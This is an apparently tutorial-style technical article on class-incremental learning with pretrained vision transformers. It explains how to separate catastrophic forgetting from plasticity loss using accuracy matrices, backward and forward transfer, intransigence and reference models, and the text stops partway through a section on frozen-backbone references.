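# Catastrophic forgetting versus plasticity loss in class-incremental learning with pretrained vision transformers

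## Class-incremental learning with a pretrained vision transformer

Class-incremental learning is the problem of training one classifier on successive groups of new classes, so that after each group it can sort an image into any of the classes seen so far. Each group of classes, with its training data, is called a task. A classifier trained this way is usually less accurate than one trained on all the classes together. One cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on later tasks damages what the network learned on earlier ones. Another is that the network learns later tasks less well, either because it has become harder to train (plasticity loss) or because the training method limits what can change in the network.

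The running example is a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, that has to learn CIFAR-100. This dataset covers 100 kinds of object and animal, with 500 training and 100 test images each. Researchers shuffle the classes and split them into ten tasks of ten classes. During task 4, the training data contain only that task's ten classes, but the test afterward covers all forty classes seen so far. *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used this model and dataset, and *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026) still does.

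### From patches to class scores

A transformer takes a sequence of vectors as input, so the image must first be converted into one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) does this by cutting the image into square patches. The 16 in ViT-B/16 is the side length of a patch in pixels. CIFAR-100 images are 32 × 32 pixels, and researchers enlarge them to 224 × 224 to match the pretraining format. This gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, which in this model also has 768 entries, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The network also puts a class token at the front of the sequence. This is a vector that corresponds to no part of the image and starts from the same learned value for every image.

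The 197 vectors then pass through twelve blocks of the same design. In each block, an attention module computes weights over the whole sequence for every vector and forms a weighted sum, so the class token can take in information from any patch. A feed-forward module, a small two-layer network, then processes each vector separately. Each module adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input.

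After the last block, the class token holds 768 numbers, which are the features of the image. The layers up to this point form the backbone, which contains nearly all of the model's 86 million weights. The head is a single linear layer. For each class k it has a vector w(k) of 768 weights, and the score of class k for an image x is the dot product w(k) · φ(x), where φ(x) is the feature vector. The model predicts the class with the highest score. Moving from ImageNet to other classes means replacing the head. In the running example, each task adds ten weight vectors to the new head, and the finished head for 100 classes has less than a thousandth as many weights as the backbone.

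### With and without the name of the task

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish settings by the information available at test time. Suppose a network first trains on cats and dogs and later on cows and horses. In task-incremental learning each test image comes with the name of its task, so an image from the first task only has to go under "cat" or "dog". In class-incremental learning the name is missing and all four answers are open. The network must now also separate cats from cows, though no training step ever showed it the two together.

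Class-incremental learning is much harder than task-incremental learning. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, plain sequential training of a small convolutional network (an older type of image model) reached 61.43% accuracy when the task was named and 7.71% when it was not. Training on all the tasks at once gave 78.78% and 49.78%, respectively. A network that assigned every test image to one of the ten newest classes could score at most 10%, and the 7.71% is consistent with that behaviour. The two settings also differed in training, because each task in the task-incremental runs trained its own output units. Even so, the results show that a good task-incremental score is weak evidence that a method will work without task labels. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe class-incremental learning as a combination of two problems,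 telling classes apart within a task and inferring which task an image came from, and note that the second is often particularly difficult.

### Three ways to use the pretrained weights

The most direct approach is sequential fine-tuning: keep training all the weights, backbone and head, on each task in turn.

A second approach, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, freezes the pretrained model and trains small added modules (*Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning*, 2026). The modules may be prompts (extra learned vectors that join the sequence of patches), adapters (small layers inserted into the network) or low-rank updates (a correction to a weight matrix, stored as the product of two thin matrices). L2P, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps a pool of ten prompts with five vectors each. For every image, it computes features with the frozen model, compares them with a learned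 key for each prompt, and adds the five best-matching prompts to the input. The prompts and keys add 46,080 parameters, or 0.05% of the model. The distinction from full fine-tuning is not always clear. *A Good Start Matters* (2025) trains low-rank updates in the top layers and then merges them into the backbone, so the backbone changes from task to task.

The third approach freezes the backbone and fits only a head. In *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2023) did this with almost no training. Their SimpleCIL averages the features of each class's training images and uses that average as w(k). On VTAB, a varied collection of image tasks, it beat L2P and a second prompt method by 5%.

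For CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the published results with an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16 look like this:

| Weights in training | Source | Accuracy after ten tasks (%) | Joint training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, one large learning rate | Wang and colleagues | 33.61 | 90.85 |
| All, small learning rate for the backbone | Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SLCA* | 88.86 | 93.22 |
| Prompts and head | Wang and colleagues | 83.83 | 90.85 |
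| Head only, trained step by step | Wang and colleagues | 17.72 | 90.85 |

In the first row, fine-tuning appears far worse than prompting. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the learning rate, the size of each training step. Earlier baselines had used a single rate, such as 0.005, for the entire network. With rates of 0.0001 for the backbone and 0.01 for the head, fine-tuning ended 4.4 points below joint training, whereas L2P had ended 7.0 points below its own joint reference. The forgetting in the 2021 fine-tuning figures was therefore largely due to a poorly chosen learning rate.

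The last row has the worst result of the four, even though its backbone never changed and the features of old classes were as good at the end as at the beginning. This is probably because the head trains on new classes without any old images, so nothing keeps the scores of old classes competitive. Class averages avoid this failure because later tasks never alter them.

### Forgetting, plasticity loss and restricted updating

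Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Training on a new task moves the weights towards values that work well for that task but generally not for earlier ones. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi point out that the same network can learn the old and new tasks when their examples are interleaved, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

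Plasticity loss is a decline, caused by earlier training, in how well a network learns new data when it is free to update. To measure it separately from forgetting, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, kept all the old data as they added new classes. They trained an 18-layer residual network, a convolutional design, from random weights, adding the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. At every stage they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same classes. The older network was ahead at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and finished with 5% lower accuracy. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, found plasticity loss in a vision transformer too. They trained a ViT-B/16 on 200 successive five-class tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, telling it which task each image belonged to. Its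 average accuracy was 14.9% below that of a model whose weights they reset before each task.

In restricted updating, the method itself limits how much the network can change, for instance by freezing the backbone or penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The network may then learn new classes poorly even though it has lost none of its ability to learn. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, found an example among methods from before pretrained transformers became dominant. They trained residual networks on 500 ImageNet classes and then on five further groups of 100. To evaluate the backbones, they fitted a new head to each one using the full data. For five of the methods, the final backbone was hardly better than the one from before the first new group, which means these methods had prevented forgetting largely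 by learning almost nothing new.

Much of the literature uses "low plasticity" both when a network has become hard to train and when the method restricts how much the network can change. *Adapt before Continual Learning* (Lu, Feng et al., 2025), for example, measures plasticity as the average of the best accuracy reached on each task, which drops in either case. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, because loosening a restriction doesn't help a network that has stopped responding to training.

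Class-incremental learning faces the stability-plasticity dilemma, which *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) describes as the difficulty of retaining performance on prior tasks while maximizing it on the current one. Changes that help a new task tend to harm old ones, and protecting old tasks tends to hinder learning new ones. Mean accuracy does not show this trade-off, since a model with 0% accuracy on its first task and 100% on its second has the same mean as a model with those figures reversed.

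### The exact question

Write a(t,i) for the accuracy on task i after training through task t, and let T be the number of tasks. Let r(i) be the accuracy on task i of a reference model, one trained without the handicap under study. The final shortfall on task i then splits in two:

r(i) − a(T,i) = [r(i) − a(i,i)] + [a(i,i) − a(T,i)]

The first bracket is the model's gap to the reference when training on the task ended, and the second is the drop in its score afterwards. Suppose the reference scores 93% on task 6, and the model scores 90% just after learning it and 84% at the end. Of the final 9-point gap, 3 points were already there when training on the task ended and 6 came from the later drop.

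Forgetting belongs in the second bracket. Plasticity loss belongs in the first, because it lowers the scores that later tasks reach when they are learned but does not by itself lower a score that an old task has already reached. The sequence cannot cause plasticity loss on task 1, which is learned first, or forgetting on the last task. The dominant failure is the one that accounts for more of the final shortfall, averaged over the tasks. The first bracket alone does not measure plasticity loss, because it also includes the effect of restricted updating.

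In class-incremental learning, the model chooses among ten classes when a(1,1) is measured and among a hundred when a(10,1) is measured, so its accuracy on task 1 would probably fall even if it retained everything. Wang and colleagues report 7.63 points of forgetting for L2P and a total gap to joint training of 7.02 points. Some of those 7.63 points reflect having more classes to choose from, which the joint model faced as well, so the figures don't establish that forgetting explains the entire gap or that L2P learned new tasks without any loss. A fair split needs a reference model that chooses among the same classes at the same point in the task sequence.

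Forgetting and plasticity loss together may not explain the whole gap between sequential and joint training. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, argue for a third component: a network that is never trained on two sets of data together can miss features that would serve both. In their demonstration on handwritten digits, task 1 is to tell odd digits from even in clean images, task 2 is to tell small digits from large in noisy images, and the test is to tell odd from even in noisy images. To rule out forgetting, they stored a copy of the backbone after each task and fitted a new linear head to the combined features of all the copies. This beat ordinary sequential training, but a single network trained on both tasks' data together did better still, even though the stored copies had forgotten nothing.

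The same ordering appeared when they split ordinary image datasets into four random chunks, with no change of classes. The size of the effect does not carry over to the running example, which is a different setting. But there too, part of the gap to joint training may be due to neither forgetting nor plasticity loss, in which case an analyst who measures one and attributes the rest of the gap to the other will overstate the other.

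### What pretraining changes

Most of the older evidence on forgetting and plasticity loss comes from networks that started from random weights and had to learn their features during the task sequence. A pretrained ViT has useful features before task 1, as the success of plain class averages shows, so it needs to change less for each task. Plasticity loss should therefore matter less, at least over ten tasks.

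Pretraining also gives the model more useful features that later training can damage. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning at too high a learning rate fits these features to each task in turn, so they gradually lose their generality. This can affect both brackets, because old tasks lose accuracy and later tasks start from poorer features than the first one did, which may lower their initial scores. The damage can be avoided by fine-tuning the backbone slowly. When Zhang and colleagues did this and then fitted a new head on all the classes, accuracy came close to that of joint training, so the head accounted for most of the gap that remained after slow fine-tuning.

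Zhou and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks and found that a fine-tuned ViT was better on new classes and a frozen one was better on old classes. Freezing the backbone hurts accuracy on new classes more when the new images are further from the pretraining data, and CIFAR-100 is a mild test of this. Lu and colleagues used a harder one, ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because standard ImageNet classifiers misclassify them. They let the backbone adapt briefly before each 20-class task, then froze it for the rest of the training. L2P's final accuracy rose from 42.58% to 48.65%, so keeping the backbone frozen throughout had caused at least six points of its shortfall.

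## Computing backward and forward transfer

Splitting a task's shortfall into its two parts requires the model's accuracy on the task right after training on it and again at the end of the sequence. Both values come from the accuracy matrix, a table of test results. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed this matrix along with definitions of backward and forward transfer that many later papers use or adapt.

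### Filling in the accuracy matrix

The experimenter sets aside test images for every task before training starts and never uses them to update the weights. After training on task 1, the model classifies the test images of task 1, and its accuracy is a(1,1). After training on task 2, the model classifies the test images of tasks 1 and 2, which gives a(2,1) and a(2,2). Each further task adds a row with one more entry than the previous row, so ten tasks give 55 entries.

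Here is the matrix for a constructed example, Model A, which learns four tasks (all figures in %):

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 94 | | | |
| Task 2 | 84 | 93 | | |
| Task 3 | 72 | 81 | 93 | |
| Task 4 | 62 | 70 | 78 | 92 |

Each column shows how accuracy on one task changes during training. Accuracy on task 1 starts at 94% and falls to 62% as the model trains on three more tasks. The diagonal holds the learning accuracies, a(i,i), and the bottom row holds the accuracies after the last task.

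Two matrices are comparable only if both models chose among the same classes. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, call class-incremental testing single-head evaluation and task-incremental testing multi-head evaluation. The choice of evaluation affects measured forgetting as well as accuracy. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, trained a network on handwritten digits, two new digits per task, with no protection against forgetting. Between the end of training on a task and the end of the sequence, accuracy on that task fell by an average of 99.10 points when the network chose among all the digits, and by 4.98 points when it was given the task identity. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave their CIFAR-100 network a separate classifier for each task, so their results on that dataset are multi-head.

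### Averages, and how they fit together

Three averages summarise the matrix:

- final average accuracy = [a(T,1) + a(T,2) + … + a(T,T)] / T
- mean learning accuracy = [a(1,1) + a(2,2) + … + a(T,T)] / T
- backward transfer = the sum of a(T,i) − a(i,i) over tasks 1 to T−1, divided by T−1

Backward transfer leaves out the last task because no training follows it. A negative value means that accuracy on earlier tasks fell on average. *New Insights for the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning* (2023) and *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) both measure plasticity by mean learning accuracy.

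The three are tied together. For every task,

a(T,i) = a(i,i) + [a(T,i) − a(i,i)]

Now average both sides over all T tasks. The left side becomes the final average accuracy, and the a(i,i) terms become the mean learning accuracy. The bracket is zero for task T, so the brackets add up to (T−1) times the backward transfer. Dividing by T gives

final average accuracy = mean learning accuracy + ((T−1)/T) × backward transfer

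We can use the identity to recover learning accuracy from papers that leave it out. On the digit tasks, Buzzega and colleagues compared two methods that each stored 200 old examples. Plain replay, which mixes the stored examples into the new training data, had a final accuracy of 80.43% and a backward transfer of −21.36 points. iCaRL, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features, had a final accuracy of 70.51% and a backward transfer of −11.73 points. There were five tasks, so mean learning accuracy was 80.43 + 0.8 × 21.36 = 97.5% for replay and 70.51 + 0.8 × 11.73 = 79.9% for iCaRL. iCaRL forgot about half as much as replay but still finished ten points lower because it had learned the tasks less well.

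The identity holds only for backward transfer as defined above. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2018) uses "backward transfer" for an average of the changes after every task, not just after the last one.

### Forgetting measured from the best past score

Backward transfer ignores whatever happens between its two measurements. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore compare the final accuracy on a task with the best accuracy the model had on it at any earlier stage:

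forgetting of task i = max{a(1,i), …, a(T−1,i)} − a(T,i)

In their example, accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 after training on task 1, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the next three tasks. The change from the first measurement to the last is −0.2, but forgetting is 0.3 because it is measured from the peak of 0.8, reached when training on task 2 improved accuracy on task 1.

Averaged over tasks 1 to T−1, forgetting is never smaller than backward transfer with its sign reversed, since a(i,i) is one of the values under the maximum. The two are equal when accuracy on every task peaks right after the model learns it, as in Model A. Buzzega and colleagues report 96.39 points on both for training with no protection against forgetting on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100. The two can differ with replay, because the stored examples give the model more practice on old tasks. For iCaRL on CIFAR-10,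 with the task known, backward transfer was −1.01 and forgetting was 2.63.

When a paper reports only peak-based forgetting, the identity gives an upper limit on learning accuracy. In the running example, the prompt-based method L2P ended at 83.83% with 7.63 points of forgetting over ten tasks. Its mean learning accuracy was therefore at most 83.83 + 0.9 × 7.63 = 90.7%.

A drop in points also doesn't show what fraction of its accuracy a model lost. A fall from 90% to 75% and a fall from 30% to 15% are both 15 points, but the first is a sixth of the original accuracy and the second is half. *The Importance of Being Lazy* proposes a forgetting rate that averages the relative drops. This is better for comparing models that reached very different accuracies, but relative drops cannot be added to a learning gap in points to give the total shortfall.

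### Two models with the same final accuracy

Model B learns the same four tasks as Model A. Its accuracies just after learning are 94, 80, 70 and 62%, and it ends at 92, 79, 69 and 62%. Its final average accuracy is 75.5%, exactly the same as Model A's. Suppose that a reference model reaches r(i) = 95% on every task. Both models then finish 19.5 points short on average, but the split of each task's shortfall is quite different (in points):

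| Task | A: r(i) − a(i,i) | A: a(i,i) − a(T,i) | B: r(i) − a(i,i) | B: a(i,i) − a(T,i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 23 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 15 | 25 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 1.0 |

Model A learned every task almost as well as the reference, then lost most of that accuracy. Model B kept nearly everything it learned but learned each new task less well than the one before.

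Backward transfer is −23.3 points for A and −1.3 for B. It averages over three tasks and the shortfall over four, which is why A's 23.3-point loss exceeds its entire shortfall of 19.5 points. Multiplying the losses by 3/4 converts them to shares of the shortfall, the 17.5 and 1.0 points in the table. The same correction applies to the L2P results, where 7.63 points of forgetting seemed to exceed the 7.02-point gap to joint training. Averaged over all ten tasks, the forgetting is at most 6.87 points.

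Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advise choosing the model with larger backward and forward transfer when two models have similar final accuracy. Judged by backward transfer, that would be Model B. But the identity implies that when two models have the same final accuracy, the one with better backward transfer must have lower learning accuracy. Following the advice therefore means favouring old tasks over new ones, and someone who mostly needs to recognise the newest classes would want Model A.

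The split shows when the accuracy shortfall arose but not why, so Model B's 18.5 points could reflect either plasticity loss or restricted updating. Chaudhry and colleagues call r(i) − a(i,i) intransigence when the reference is a model trained on all the data so far. Some recent work, such as *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* (Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and colleagues, 2026), reports intransigence alongside final accuracy and forgetting.

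Real models come close to both patterns. In the CIFAR-10 results of *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), a fine-tuned ViT had a mean learning accuracy of 99.36% but then lost 89.74 percentage points to forgetting. A residual network trained with iCaRL lost only 1.54 points, but its mean learning accuracy was 75.79%, compared with 97.21% for the same network under plain fine-tuning.

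### Backward transfer close to zero

A backward transfer near zero does not prove success, because a model that learned nothing has nothing to forget. For example, in one baseline, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a separate small network on each of 20 tasks of rotated digits. Later training could not change the earlier networks, so backward transfer was zero. The final average accuracy was 56%, whereas a single network trained on the shuffled data of all the tasks reached 83%.

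A strong penalty on weight changes can have a similar effect. Buzzega and colleagues note that raising the penalty is an easy way to get good backward transfer, because the model preserves old knowledge but fails to learn the current task properly. For this reason, *CODA-Prompt* (2022), which trains prompts for a pretrained ViT, treats forgetting as secondary to final accuracy and reads low forgetting with low accuracy as a sign of reduced adaptation. In robot control, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that models without pretraining could show little forgetting because they had failed to learn the new tasks.

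It therefore makes sense to check the diagonal before interpreting backward transfer. *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) first confirms that its text model beats a simple table of symbol-pair frequencies in every domain. In the running example, the simplest baseline is guessing, which gets 2.5% right after task 4, when there are forty classes to choose from. A frozen pretrained backbone with class averages is a much more demanding baseline.

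Negative backward transfer does not prove that a model learned anything. In *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023) calculated the scores of a classifier that guesses at random on five tasks of two classes. Its accuracy falls from 50% with two classes to 10% with ten, which produces an average forgetting of 16.04 points. For ten tasks of ten classes, the same calculation gives only 2.1 points, because accuracy starts at 10% and ends at 1%. A trained model may lose more than that to the growing number of classes, because it starts with higher accuracy.

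Michel and colleagues propose rescaling accuracy and forgetting by the random classifier's results. This helps compare different stages of one sequence. But their scaling factors reach 1 at the last task, so the final figures don't change.

### Rival definitions of forward transfer

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on a later one. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give results with opposite signs. In a constructed case, the ViT of the running example reaches task 4 with a head that has had outputs for all 100 classes from the start. Before training on task 4, it gets 0% of the task's images right, while an untrained network gets 1% right by guessing. After training, the ViT reaches 90%, and a fresh model choosing among the same classes reaches 92%. Averaged over the whole of training on task 4, accuracy is 80% for the ViT and 75% for the fresh model.

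| Definition | Calculation | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, minus a chance baseline | 0 − 1 | −1 point |
| Gain from training on the task | 90 − 0 | +90 points |
| Accuracy after training, minus a fresh model's | 90 − 92 | −2 points |
| Learning speed against a fresh model | (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) | +0.20 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato originally defined forward transfer as the average of a(i−1,i) − b(i) over tasks 2 to T, where a(i−1,i) is the model's accuracy on task i just before training on it, and b(i) is the accuracy of the randomly initialised network on the same task. A positive value means that the model can already do part of a task it has not trained on. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) replaces b(i) with the model's accuracy before the sequence, which can be a much stronger baseline if that model is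 pretrained.

This definition of forward transfer does not work in class-incremental learning because of the classification head. If the head grows with each task, it has no weight vectors for the classes of task 4 until task 4 begins. The model cannot predict those classes, so a(3,4), its accuracy on task 4 after training on task 3, is zero however good its features are. If the head has all its outputs from the start, the classes of task 4 are wrong answers for every image in tasks 1 to 3. Ordinary training therefore pushes their scores down, and accuracy on task 4 drops from chance to about zero.

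The results of Buzzega and colleagues fit this account. For unprotected training on CIFAR-10, where guessing among ten outputs gets 10% right, forward transfer was −9.09 points. On rotated digits, where every task has the same ten classes, it was +48.94. They conclude that this kind of transfer is impossible when each task brings different classes. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues dropped the baseline and averaged all the entries above the diagonal. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, this gave exactly 0.1000 for all five strategies they tested. Average accuracy over the sequence was 38% for a strategy with no special protection against forgetting and 72% for one that retrained on all the data so far.

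The definition does work for CLIP, which matches images with written class names and so can score a class before training on its images. *Little by Little* (2025) uses accuracy on future tasks to measure how much of this pretrained ability the model retains as it trains on the task sequence.

*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines forward transfer as the average of a(i,i) − a(i−1,i), the improvement from training on each task. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* reports the same difference for each task but calls it adaptation gain, which avoids confusion. *RL Forgets!* (2026) measures plasticity with a close variant that subtracts the model's accuracy on each task without any training on that task.

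With a growing head, a(i−1,i) is zero, so the gain equals the learning accuracy. Averaging the diagonals without task 1, the gain would be 92.7 points for Model A and 70.7 for Model B. Kim and colleagues found gains above 80 points when they scored the trained head, largely because training had created outputs for the new classes. The gains averaged less than 5 points when they used a linear probe, which is a new linear head fitted to frozen features.

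The gain is also linked by definition to backward transfer, because a(i,i) enters the two with opposite signs. If a model happens to score one point higher right after learning a task, its gain rises by a point and its backward transfer on that task falls by a point. Some negative correlation is therefore expected from the arithmetic alone, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and is not in itself evidence of a stability-plasticity trade-off.

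**Comparison with a fresh model.** *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) computes forward transfer from a(i,i) minus the accuracy of an independent model trained only on task i. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same formula, with a randomly initialised model as the reference, but credits it to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), whose own formula uses the accuracy before training. A paper that cites Lopez-Paz and Ranzato may therefore not be using their definition. For a pretrained ViT, a reference that starts from random weights is also a poor choice, because the difference would mostly reflect the benefit of pretraining.

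**Learning speed.** Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, studied a simulated robot arm that learned 20 manipulation tasks, with a million training steps for each. They compared entire learning curves. If AUC(i) is the average success rate during training on task i, and AUC_ref(i) is the same average for a fresh model trained on that task alone, then

forward transfer on task i = [AUC(i) − AUC_ref(i)] / [1 − AUC_ref(i)]

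The denominator is the room for improvement above the fresh model's curve. This definition can detect a model that reaches the same final accuracy sooner than the fresh model. Many of the tested methods controlled forgetting fairly well but reduced forward transfer.

The ratio becomes unstable when the fresh model learns a task almost immediately. If the fresh model averages 0.98 and the continually trained model averages 0.97, forward transfer is −0.5, and if the fresh model averages 1, the ratio is undefined. Wołczyk and colleagues avoided such tasks, and *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) excludes them from the calculation. The ratio could also be unstable for a pretrained ViT that learns ten everyday object classes within a few passes over the data. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) instead compares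 the number of passes a transformer needs to reach 90% accuracy with the number a randomly initialised one needs. This avoids the unstable ratio but gives no figure for a model that never reaches 90%.

### Why forward transfer is not plasticity

Sun and colleagues define plasticity as a model's capacity to adapt to new information. None of the definitions of forward transfer measures this capacity on its own.

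Accuracy on a task before training on it cannot measure plasticity, because the model has not yet adapted to the task. A CLIP model with every weight frozen could score very well on this measure, even though it cannot learn.

The gain from training depends on how much was left to learn as well as on the model's plasticity. Suppose a linear probe on a pretrained ViT scores 93% on a task before the backbone trains on it and 95% afterwards, a gain of 2 points. If earlier tasks had damaged the features, the probe might instead score 70% before training and 94% afterwards, a gain of 24 points. Ranking the two models by gain would make the damaged one look far more plastic, even though it ends up slightly worse.

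Comparing final accuracy or learning speed with a fresh model is a closer measure of plasticity, but it combines two effects. Earlier tasks may leave features that help with the next task, and they may also make the network harder to train. If the features add 5 points and the reduced trainability removes 5, forward transfer is zero and the plasticity loss is invisible. *ARROW* (2026), which measures forward transfer relative to the score of a model trained on one task, treats zero as optimal plasticity when the tasks are unrelated. A random split of CIFAR-100 produces related tasks, with similar animals and vehicles in different tasks, so some positive transfer is likely and zero may already be a bad result. Restricted updating can also lower the score without any plasticity loss. Wołczyk and colleagues point out that learning speed also depends on the training settings.

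*Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) measures plasticity by comparing the loss on one training example before and after a single update on that example. Plasticity is 1 − (loss after / loss before), with negative values set to zero. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, plasticity is 0.25. Unlike forward transfer, this directly measures how the network responds to an update. But the score depends on the size of the update, and a network that memorises the example can score as highly as one that learns something about its class.

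## Choosing the models to compare against

The choice of reference model, which supplies r(i), affects the first part of a task's shortfall, r(i) − a(i,i), but not the later drop, a(i,i) − a(T,i). Two analysts with the same accuracy matrix can therefore disagree about which is larger because they chose different references.

### Intransigence

Chaudhry and colleagues define the intransigence of task k as

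I(k) = r(k) − a(k,k)

where r(k) is the accuracy on task k of a standard classifier trained on the data of tasks 1 to k together. The value lies between −100 and 100 points, and lower is better. They allow other references, depending on what is feasible, and accept an approximation where joint training costs too much.

In the earlier example, the model scored 90% on task 6 just after learning it and 84% at the end, a later drop of 6 points. Here are constructed scores for five possible references:

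| Reference model | Accuracy on task 6 (%) | Intransigence (points) | Larger part of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the checkpoint, task 6 alone | 98 | 8 | Learning gap |
| Joint training on tasks 1–6 from the checkpoint | 93 | 3 | Later drop |
| Joint training continued from stage to stage | 92 | 2 | Later drop |
| Frozen backbone, new head fitted on tasks 1–6 | 88 | −2 | Later drop |
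| Randomly initialised network, tasks 1–6 | 60 | −30 | Later drop |

The model and its later drop are the same in every row, yet intransigence ranges from 8 to −30 points.

### A fresh copy trained on the new task alone

The 8-point gap in the top row is mostly an artefact, because the fresh copy's predictions are limited to ten classes while the model's can be any of sixty. For a fair comparison, the model's predictions should also be limited to the ten classes of task 6. If it then scores 97%, the gap is 1 point. This corrected gap cannot be added to the 6-point drop, because that drop was measured with predictions allowed over all the classes seen so far.

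When both models train on the same classes, the comparison shows whether the earlier tasks made the model a better or worse starting point for learning. The copy should train with the same method as the model, including any frozen layers or penalties, so that these restrictions affect both equally. A second copy, trained with all its weights free to change, then shows how much the restrictions limit learning, because the two copies are otherwise identical.

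This gap is the negative of forward transfer measured against a fresh model, so a small gap does not rule out plasticity loss. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* compared three methods with independent single-task models on a split CIFAR sequence. The paper's own method beat the independent models by 6.1 points on average. The other two beat them by 1.8 and 0.17 points, which is within the noise. Such results show only that the earlier tasks did no net harm.

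### Joint training on all the data so far

Joint training from the pretrained checkpoint is the best reference for measuring the learning gap, because the joint model starts from the same weights as the sequential one and chooses among the same classes. The joint model's lead does not show what causes the gap, and part of that lead comes from having old images during training.

Low or negative intransigence can also be misleading. Aguilar and colleagues trained a residual network from random weights on CIFAR-10, which researchers usually split into five tasks of two classes. With a learning rate of 0.001 and no protection against forgetting, the network had an intransigence of −1.55 points against a joint model. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret a negative value as positive forward transfer, but the network's final accuracy was only 19.04%, about what it would score if it got 95% of the last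 task right and everything else wrong.

A network that assigns almost every image to the two newest classes has an advantage over the joint model on the newest task, because it rarely mistakes images from those classes for any of the other eight. This bias raises a(k,k), which makes the learning gap look smaller and the later drop look larger by the same amount. Scoring both models a second time, with only the new task's classes as possible answers, removes the advantage.

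Joint references take a lot of compute. With ten tasks of ten classes each, training a separate joint model at every stage covers 10 + 20 + … + 100 = 550 classes' worth of images per epoch, 5.5 times as many as training only the final joint model.

### Joint training continued from stage to stage

A joint model can also keep its weights between stages and train at each stage on all the data so far. Like the sequential model, it has already been trained on earlier stages, but it still trains on the old images. If it performs worse than a joint model that restarts from the checkpoint at each stage, the gap is an estimate of plasticity loss. Dohare and colleagues found their 5% loss this way, in networks that started from random weights.

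The estimate also depends on the mix of old and new data. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) argues that a large store of old examples reduces forgetting but weakens the learning signal from new ones, so the network mostly reuses what it has already learned. By task 10 of the running example, nine-tenths of the images in a joint run are old. A continued model already fits those images, and it may learn the new ones slowly even if its weights have not lost plasticity.

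The length of training matters too. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) compares continued training with training from scratch by the number of iterations needed to reach a target accuracy. A score of 2 at its 99% level means that the continued model reached 99% of the from-scratch model's final accuracy in half the iterations. If training stops early, this faster early progress can hide that the continued model would have ended up with lower accuracy.

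### A frozen backbone with a new head

The frozen-backbone reference measures how well the pretrained features work without further training. If a sequentially trained model finishes with lower accuracy than this reference, freezing its backbone would have worked better. Subtracting the reference's accuracy from that of joint training with all weights trainable gives the accuracy lost by freezing.

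Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, measured this cost with DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. Their head models each class as a Gaussian distribution of features, with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes, after mapping the features into a higher-dimensional space. Like plain class averages, these statistics need no gradient training. With the base-size DINOv2, the results were:

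| Dataset | Joint fine-tuning (%) | Frozen backbone (%) | Cost of freezing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.30 | 88.81 | 1.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 86.43 | 83.18 | 3.25 |
| Stanford Cars (196 classes) | 87.47 | 87.45 | 0.02 |

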